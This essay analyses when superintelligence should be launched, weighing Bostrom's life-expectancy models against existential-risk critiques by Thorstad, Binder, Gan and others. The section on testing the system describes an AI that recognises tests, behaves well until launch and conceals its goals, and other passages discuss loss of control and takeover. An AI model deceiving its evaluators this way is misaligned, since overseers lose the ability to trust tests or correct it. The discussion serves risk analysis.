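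Even if the end date is fixed, advancing progress usually does less good than reducing existential risk, because its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. The exception is a future whose final years are far better than its average ones.

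### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's calculation assumes that people get past existential risk. The philosopher David Thorstad considers what follows if they don't. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that high existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. Many people who want to reduce the risk also think it is very high, and his argument puts these two views in tension, though they seem to support each other.

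His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk entirely would guarantee this century's value and leave the same prospects afterwards, worth another four centuries, so the gain would be one century's worth. Cutting this century's risk from 20 per cent to 19 would gain a twentieth of that, or five years' worth of value, which is far less than ten million years.

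The picture improves if later centuries are worth more than the present one, as they would be if humanity spread through space. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like our own:

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
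| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row represents a civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed. Even in that case, a risk of 20 per cent a century keeps the benefit fairly modest, because humanity is unlikely to last long enough to spread far.

A constant risk also strengthens the case against delay. Suppose the 20 per cent risk per century applies both before and after superintelligence arrives. Ten years of waiting then carries a 2.2 per cent chance that humanity will be gone before it can benefit. The wait would be justified only if it raised humanity's chance of surviving the transition by about the same proportion, for example from 80 per cent to nearly 82. That increase is about two million times Bostrom's threshold.

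Thorstad thinks his opponents' best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall permanently to a much lower level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a 20 per cent risk in each, and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent a century, his formula values a one-tenth cut in this century's risk at 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the figures fall to 0.4 and 3. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person facing a weekend of danger should do everything possible to survive, while the person facing a year of it will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

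Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. One argument that it will is that richer societies care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Another argument is that people will be safer once they live on several planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a hostile superintelligence able to conquer the Earth.

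He leaves aside the suggestion that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by bringing civilisation under a single authority that could control the risks, because he couldn't deal with it properly in one paper. This is a large omission for the debate about superintelligence, because the technology people want to hasten or delay may itself determine whether risk stays high.

Thorstad's critics reply that his opponents don't need to know that the danger will pass. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if there is only a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸. The argument may not need to rely on a tiny chance of an enormous number, which some readers will distrust. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either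 a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

Thorstad's argument defeats Bostrom's conclusion only for someone who is almost sure that the danger will never pass. Suppose that humanity, having survived the arrival of superintelligence, has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and a 90 per cent chance of facing a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century. Cutting the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point would then justify about a million years of delay, instead of the ten million calculated earlier, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than one part in ten million. If the chance of the long future is only 1 per cent, the threshold is one part in a million.

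Such confidence would be hard to justify, but so would confidence in a billion safe years. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average less than about one in 14 million. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing risk, and anyone who simply multiplies by a billion years is open to that criticism.

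### If extra lives add less and less

Bostrom also assumes in his sums that the trillionth happy life adds as much value as the first. Value might instead level off, for instance because much of a civilisation's value lies in its variety, and after enough people there is little variety left to add. Bostrom replied that his conclusion holds as long as one important part of value keeps adding up. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković mention another reason value might level off in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). The expansion of the universe will eventually cut clusters of galaxies off from one another, so a civilisation that cared about staying in contact with all its parts would gain little by spreading beyond the largest cluster that gravity holds together.

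Levelling off reduces the stakes, but it doesn't favour speed. A limit on how much value a civilisation can produce in a year makes *w* smaller, which doesn't change the comparison because *w* cancelled out of it. If the limit is on the total value of all the lives there will ever be, delay matters even less. A civilisation that would have come close to that limit in a million years loses almost nothing by getting there ten years late, but it still loses nearly everything if it dies out early.

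The exception is a limit so low that the present generation makes up a noticeable share of the total. Suppose the whole future could never be worth more than 100 billion lives, and that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. At 150,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay would allow about 550 million deaths, or 0.55 per cent of the limit. To be justified, the delay would then have to cut the risk by more than half a percentage point.

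### Is there a duty to create people?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined one war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and another that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse than the first, although the number of deaths is nearly the same. Many people agree. The impersonal view explains why, but *High risk, low reward* lists several other explanations that philosophers have offered, including the end of every culture and family and the abandonment of projects that people had hoped others would finish. Someone can care about all of these without thinking that 10²⁹ unborn people have a claim to be created.

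Most of us don't think that a couple who stop at two children have wronged the third child they could have had. One could still believe that an extra happy life makes the world better but deny that anyone has a duty to create it. Ord's framework, for instance, measures only value, and he says it doesn't cover personal freedoms or rules that people must never break.

A person-affecting view goes further and gives no weight to the lives that delay or extinction would prevent. Bostrom pointed out that it also gives little weight to most future people who *will* exist. Any choice with large effects on the future changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different people will be born depending on the choice, and hardly any of them would have been better off under the alternative.

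If only people now alive count, the astronomical arguments for speed and for safety both fail, because both depend on people not yet born. Bostrom estimated that if nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if a technology that halts ageing could arrive within their lifetimes, living people have far more to lose, both from a catastrophe and from waiting, and he thought that someone who holds this view should put more emphasis on speed.

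## How much risk is earlier arrival worth to people now alive?

Bostrom wrote in *Astronomical Waste* that people who count only the living should put more emphasis on speed, even if the living have only a small chance of seeing the benefits. Given the poor record of technological forecasting, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a singularity or a cure for ageing within living people's lifetimes below about 1 per cent. If the benefit was a billion years of life with greatly expanded mental powers, even a 1 per cent chance could dominate the calculation, because it would amount to ten million years on average, against the 40 or so that people could otherwise expect.

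How much risk earlier arrival is worth depends partly on whether extra years and resources keep adding value. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he thought advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into wellbeing. He didn't say in 2003 how much extra risk would be worth taking, but he later tried to calculate it in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026).

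### The operation and the disease

Bostrom compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will bring many years of better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much the patient minds risk, how good life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

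The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could cure the diseases that cause most of these deaths and reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

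Bostrom is right that people are not safe without superintelligence. But when a heart patient dies in surgery, the patient's children live on, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could leave no survivors. His calculations leave out this difference because they count only how long and how well people now alive will live.

### A limit of 97 per cent

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At a constant yearly death rate of *m*, people live an average of 1/*m* more years, which here is about 1,400.

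Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, people would have 140 years left on average, although nine times out of ten they would have none. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 in total, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

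Here *x* is the probability of extinction. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher probability of building one. But some readers on the web forum LessWrong objected that failure could also be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used the machine to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure in the model meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the limit would fall to 49 per cent.

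### When to stop waiting

People could also wait for a safer design, so Bostrom next asks how long they should wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Let *P* be the present risk that a launch would kill everyone. Suppose safety work reduces this risk continuously at a rate *k*, and people wait a further short time *d*.

They gain *d* years of ordinary life. The risk also falls by *kPd*, and since a success is worth 1/*m*₁ years, that adds *kPd*/*m*₁ years on average. But they have a chance *m*₀*d* of dying before the launch, which would have been worth (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years to them. If we multiply everything by *m*₁ and divide by *d*, the gains and losses are equal when

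*m*₁ + *kP* = *m*₀(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk falls to this level, and lowers life expectancy after that. Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so that *k* is about 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 19 per cent. That takes 9.4 years, matching the figure in Bostrom's table of delays. Launching immediately would give people 700 more years on average, and launching after 9.4 years about 910. If they waited 50 years, the risk would fall to about a quarter of 1 per cent, but in the model 71 per cent of the people now alive would have died by then.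 The average would fall to about 430 years.

The rule gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
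| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The second row gives 31 years where Bostrom's table has 14.3. The 14.3 figure is the correct wait for a starting risk of 80 per cent, and it seems to have been copied into the next column by mistake.

A short wait is best when progress is slow, because waiting then hardly reduces the risk, and also when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough to justify launching. Long waits make sense when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. If there is no progress at all, the rule gives the same 97 per cent as the simple model.

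Raising the 1,400-year figure would make little difference, although some readers objected that it was arbitrary and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Even if success brought endless life, people in the example should still wait until the risk was about 19 per cent, because the prospect of a longer life makes safety more valuable as well as speed. But if people could expect only 60 years of life after a successful launch, they should wait longer, about 20 years, until the risk was 6 per cent.

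A more serious problem is the death rate before the launch. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year because that rate, if constant, gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Among just over 8 billion people, it would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so waiting a few years is much less risky for them than this rate implies. At the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, the rule in the example would be to launch when the risk reaches 6 per cent, after about 20 years. The death rate will rise as the present population ages, so the best launch date is between 9 and 20 years away.

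### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds more considerations to the model. The table shows how they affect the same example, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The second column gives the highest risk worth taking if safety never improves.

| Assumptions | Limit if safety never improves | Wait in the example | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
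| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| As above, but life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| As above, with aversion to risk | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting reduces the limit so much because most of the extra life is far away. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years now, and an expected 40 are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. Discounting has little effect on the best wait when progress on safety is fast, but it can make the wait very long when progress is slow. If a risk of 50 per cent falls by only a thousandth each year, the best wait is 142 years. Only about 3 per cent of people now alive would survive until then, even with the model's assumption that death rates don't rise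 with age, so for the rest waiting that long is the same as never launching.

If life after the launch would be much better than life now, people have more reason to launch early, but only up to a point. In the discounted example, they should not launch while the risk is above 34 per cent, however good that life might be, because another year of safety work would improve their chance of reaching it by enough to outweigh the loss from waiting. When the difference in quality is large, discounting can also start to favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

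Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. To allow for this risk aversion, he assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Studies in health economics suggest that the value of a life grows roughly as its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74. A person with that attitude to risk would still be bold, accepting a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of the life ahead. Many people would want far better odds, so they should wait longer than his table suggests.

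Some people may think that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and says it would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it because he thinks old age seems dispensable mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which medicine after a successful launch would relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently valued their time highly, but they were choosing how much of a short life to give up, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would risk to gain centuries.

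### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

In the models so far, people can launch a superintelligence at any time, and safety work always proceeds at the same rate. Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. In the first, developers don't yet have a system they could launch. In the second, they have one and can choose to pause before deploying it widely.

He expects the start of the second phase to bring a "safety windfall". Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, watch how it fails and use its abilities in their research. They will solve the easiest problems first, so progress will then slow. In a typical scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 per cent a year for five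 years and 2 per cent a year after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, but takes more than another decade to halve again.

The best pause therefore tends to end when progress slows. If developers already had such a system, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a 5 per cent risk, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years at 80 per cent. These figures are based on a 3 per cent discount rate, better life after the launch and aversion to risk.

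Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could shorten the first phase, before the system exists. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, developers will have a system ready to launch in ten years, and safety work will reduce the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. If nobody can change that date, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists and then launch it, at a risk of about 16 per cent. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan is to build it now, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Because of the windfall, safety work reduces risk fastest once the system exists, so people can hurry through the first phase without losing the quickest gains.

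In this example, getting the benefits ten years sooner raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Someone who counts future generations would draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, since Bostrom estimated in 2003 that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years.

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a windfall but no measurements, and he chose the rates to illustrate the idea. The strategy also depends on developers being able to pause. He notes that the leading ones are only a few months ahead of their rivals, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If the pause fell through in the example, hurrying would mean launching at a risk of 50 per cent instead of 30. Someone who doubts that developers would stop therefore has a reason not to hurry through the first phase. The advice to pause has better support than the advice to hurry.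 Bostrom himself thinks the length of the pause is easier to influence than the date when such a system becomes possible, and that a small change in that length would probably matter more.

The best pause also depends on how dangerous the wait is. If nearly superintelligent systems helped people to make biological weapons or start wars, more people would die during the wait. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 per cent would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. But if medicine greatly reduced the death rate before the launch, the pause would rise to 18 years, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Bostrom adds that foreseeing such an advance would be enough to justify a longer pause. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, most could expect to be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to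 wait that long.

This gives people who don't want to die soon a reason to support research on ageing as well as on superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is without superintelligence, although the surgery comparison depends on there being no other cure.

### Testing the system

Developers may not know how dangerous their system is. In the last of his models, Bostrom supposes that the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work reduces the risk, and each time it falls by a fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. The developers should lower their estimate to about 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to 64 per cent if it fails.

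The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. In another, it delays the average launch from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk from 20.2 per cent to 17.3. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

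The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't hide what it is. If even a very dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until its launch, it would keep passing, and each pass would wrongly make the developers more confident. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, replying to Dario Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might well conceal its goals or its intelligence, and says that evidence of the awareness needed to do so is already emerging in present systems. His warning applies equally to Bostrom's tests.

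### Killing most people so that a few live very long

One LessWrong reader based an objection to the paper on a footnote, where Bostrom explains that the risk in his models could more generally be the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore doesn't distinguish between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The plan would raise average life expectancy, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40, but almost everyone would find it monstrous.

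The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse than this plan. The plan's survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and the later models include other things that matter. He also thought that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. He pointed out that a lottery for survival would give people equal chances but very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

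His first reply is correct, but launching at a high risk can also be optimal in the later models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, for instance, the best time to launch under the timing rule is when it reaches 32 per cent, and a plan to kill a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest would also be monstrous. The second reply is less convincing, because a company that launches a superintelligence isn't merely letting something happen. Causing deaths as an unwanted side effect still differs from choosing victims, and we do accept some deaths of the first kind, as when a vaccine kills one person in a million and saves thousands. The objection shows that a gain in average lifespan isn't enough to justify a launch, but it doesn't show that every risk is too high.

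### What else people care about

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought Bostrom had left the patient's wishes out of the surgery comparison and let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

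Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and said he did not consider the person-affecting view correct, all things considered. He thought it could be part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what each part implied. He argued that concerns for family roughly cancel out, since an old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He suggested that AI might explain the world to people who want to understand it. As for the patient, he said that someone who makes the final decision about an operation may still want an analysis of the risks.

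The reply about families works if the concern is how long each relative lives, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. If a launch kills everyone, the grandmother and her grandchildren lose whatever they hoped would outlast them. Bostrom accepted that accounting for this wish would require an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

Another critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten the life of anyone now alive. The critic also asked what earlier generations would have done if they had followed Bostrom's reasoning. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had found an elixir with a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. Under the simple rule they should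 have drunk it, and we would probably not exist.

Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change than on present comforts, and they leave debts to later generations. Another participant cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people can care less about the future and still care whether there is one. Someone could also count only living people and still oppose a dangerous launch, because many living people want humanity to survive. Bostrom's models assume that years of life and their quality are all that matter to living people, which is harder to defend than the assumption that only living people count.

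Even a little concern for later generations changes the result considerably. In the example that led to a wait of 9.4 years, waiting 20 years instead would cut people's average remaining life by about a tenth, from 910 years to 813, but it would also cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19 per cent to 6. Anyone willing to give up that much of their own expected lifespan for humanity's sake should therefore prefer the later date. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

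### Häggström's fear

Häggström worries about how readers in power will act on such results. He had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, so the paper shocked him. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

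Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, and says in a note above the paper's LessWrong version that this work might never get done. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the launch date and trying to change it would have other effects. He adds that no single date is best for everyone, because old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than others do.

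Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, even though a superintelligence might destroy everything before the other half appears. He particularly worries about Amodei, who could act on the paper as head of Anthropic and already has strong motives to press ahead.

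Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom had already done this for the impersonal view. But he doesn't always present his conclusions as conditional. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without qualification, although the analogy is appropriate only if we ignore future generations. Readers may also remember the slogan "swift to harbor" better than its premises. The widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract includes the slogan and mentions the person-affecting view, but leaves out that the impersonal view could reverse the advice.

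## Does faster progress raise or lower the total danger?

Hastening superintelligence shortens humanity's exposure to background risks such as nuclear war, but it may raise the risk from the transition itself. People who care mainly about humanity's survival need to weigh these two effects, because speed conflicts with safety only if it adds more risk than it removes.

### When waiting improves the odds

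The simplest model of this choice is Binder's, from 2021. He assumes that a launch either destroys humanity or makes it safe for good. Humanity's overall chance is then the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance *q* that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the first number at the background rate *h* and raises the second, so people should wait as long as

(yearly gain in *q*) ÷ *q* > *h*

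and launch when the two sides are equal.

Suppose a launch today would have an 80 per cent chance of success, and another year's work would raise it to 81 per cent. The proportional gain is 1.25 per cent, so waiting is better unless the background risk is higher than about 1.25 per cent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the figure Binder uses as an illustration, waiting a year would still be better even if it raised the chance of success only to 80.1 per cent.

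If the transition risk falls at a steady rate *k* and the yearly background risk of extinction is *h*, the best time to launch is when the transition risk reaches *h*/(*k* + *h*). Bostrom's rule for people now alive has the same form, but its background rate is ordinary mortality, which is far higher than the risk of extinction. If the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years, by which time the transition risk is just under 1 per cent. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be 95 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if the launch came after 9.4 years, the best date for people now alive in Bostrom's example.

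The model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. A permanent ban therefore makes sense in this model only if people can reduce the background risk by other means.

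Binder worried that spreading safety techniques could increase the danger. A government that puts its yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent would launch at a transition risk of about 9 per cent, long before that would be best for humanity as a whole. If a new technique cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8, that government would launch immediately. But in the model the risk falls over time anyway, so without the technique it would have launched three years later at 9 per cent. The technique makes things worse only if people would have used those three years for something better, such as persuading the government to wait.

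### When slowing down achieves nothing

Binder treats the background risk as separate from AI, but unfinished AI can be dangerous too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan extends Binder's condition to cover this danger. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of it.

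In Gan's model, a system of a given ability is dangerous for every month that it runs, and each advance to a stronger system adds a danger that doesn't depend on how long the advance takes. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. That increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a slowdown normally reduces the total only if people learn something useful in the extra time. The value of an extra month is

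(share of later danger that a month's research removes) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of standing still for a month).

Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes about 8 per cent of all later danger. At the start of the 18 months, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current system is fairly harmless, so one extra month cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 72 per cent. After month 16, an extra month raises that chance, because the system is already dangerous and there is little later danger for the research to reduce.

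A twelve-month pause at the start, with computers moved from capability research to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15 per cent. But if safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to a small share of computing power would raise the risk by 5 percentage points. Forcing developers to do their research with models 21 months out of date would raise it by 17 points.

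An early pause could help even then. Companies would keep acquiring computers during the pause, so they would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan estimates the benefit at nearly 5 points. This assumes that a rapid series of advances is no more dangerous than a slow one, which is doubtful because people would have less time to notice problems.

The results also bear on Bostrom's advice to hurry until a capable system exists and then pause. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learned from weak models became useless, the best pause would start in the tenth month. It would leave a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately. If only one of those changes occurred, it would be best to pause at or near the start. So in this scenario there is little to gain from hurrying first.

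Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan derived the 8 per cent from the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 per cent to 40, and the 15 per cent figure depends on the same guess. Still, the model shows that people most need to find out how well safety research works. If it works about as well as Gan assumes, an early pause is extremely valuable, but if it hardly works, many ways of slowing down are harmful.

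### Growing out of danger

Economists have also asked whether general progress makes the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a draft he wrote at Columbia University that there may be a "time of perils" because people have the means to destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first and then end it sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) developed the idea in two steps.

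They first assume that the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. To get the total danger, they multiply the yearly danger at each level of technology by the years people spend there, then add up the results. Suppose people must spend 50 years at each of three levels, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, before reaching permanent safety. Their chance of surviving is 70 per cent. At twice the speed, they would spend 25 years at each level, and their chance would be 84 per cent. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So if the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can't reduce the chance of survival.

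That gives no reason to expect eventual safety, so the second step adds a choice. Better technology lets people consume more but makes the world more dangerous, and they can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the danger would fall if people kept their consumption constant and put all further growth into safety.

How much people spend on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. If γ is 2, they get a quarter as much. People spend little on safety at first but more as they get richer, so the yearly danger rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution. In the model, the danger falls fast enough to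 allow long-term survival only if γ is greater than 1.

In the main example, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for ten years of progress. If the leap also raised the risk from launching superintelligence from 10 to 11 per cent, the gain would disappear. Someone who accepts the whole model could still oppose hastening AI, because losing even a little preparation time could add more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

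The example also leaves out the danger of change itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world in which each new technology is a risky experiment. Speed makes no difference to the total risk from experiments if each one is equally dangerous whenever people do it, but can raise that risk if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once. Suppose that at the present pace the background risk over the whole journey is 10 per cent and the risk from change is 2.5 per cent, and that the yearly risk from change grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the pace would halve the background risk to 5 per cent and double the risk from change to 5 per cent, so the total would fall from 12.5 per cent to 10. Doubling it again would bring the total back to 12.5 per cent, with 2.5 from background risk and 10 from change.

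A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), makes this kind of balance central and concludes that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and could easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an enthusiastic review in a business newsletter, infers that slowing technology usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. But that follows only if progress is now slower than the safest rate. In the example above, someone who knew only that the safest rate was above zero couldn't tell whether to speed up or slow down.

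Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn in their 2024 paper that the argument for speed being safe applies only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. They describe a case where protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. Hastening superintelligence is more like this case than like general growth, since laws, treaties and public understanding won't necessarily advance faster because AI does.

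The prediction that richer people will buy more safety is also open to doubt. One commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that governments spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the extra safety spending might never come if an advanced AI made the decisions and people had fixed its values before they understood that growth was dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

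They have a stronger case that standing still is unsafe. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* makes this case for general readers. A world that stopped developing would keep its nuclear weapons, and sooner or later someone might use them. But people could also get better at managing existing technologies during a halt, which would reduce the danger. This is especially plausible if only advanced AI were paused, because medicine, diplomacy and most other work could continue.

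### How much danger is growth worth?

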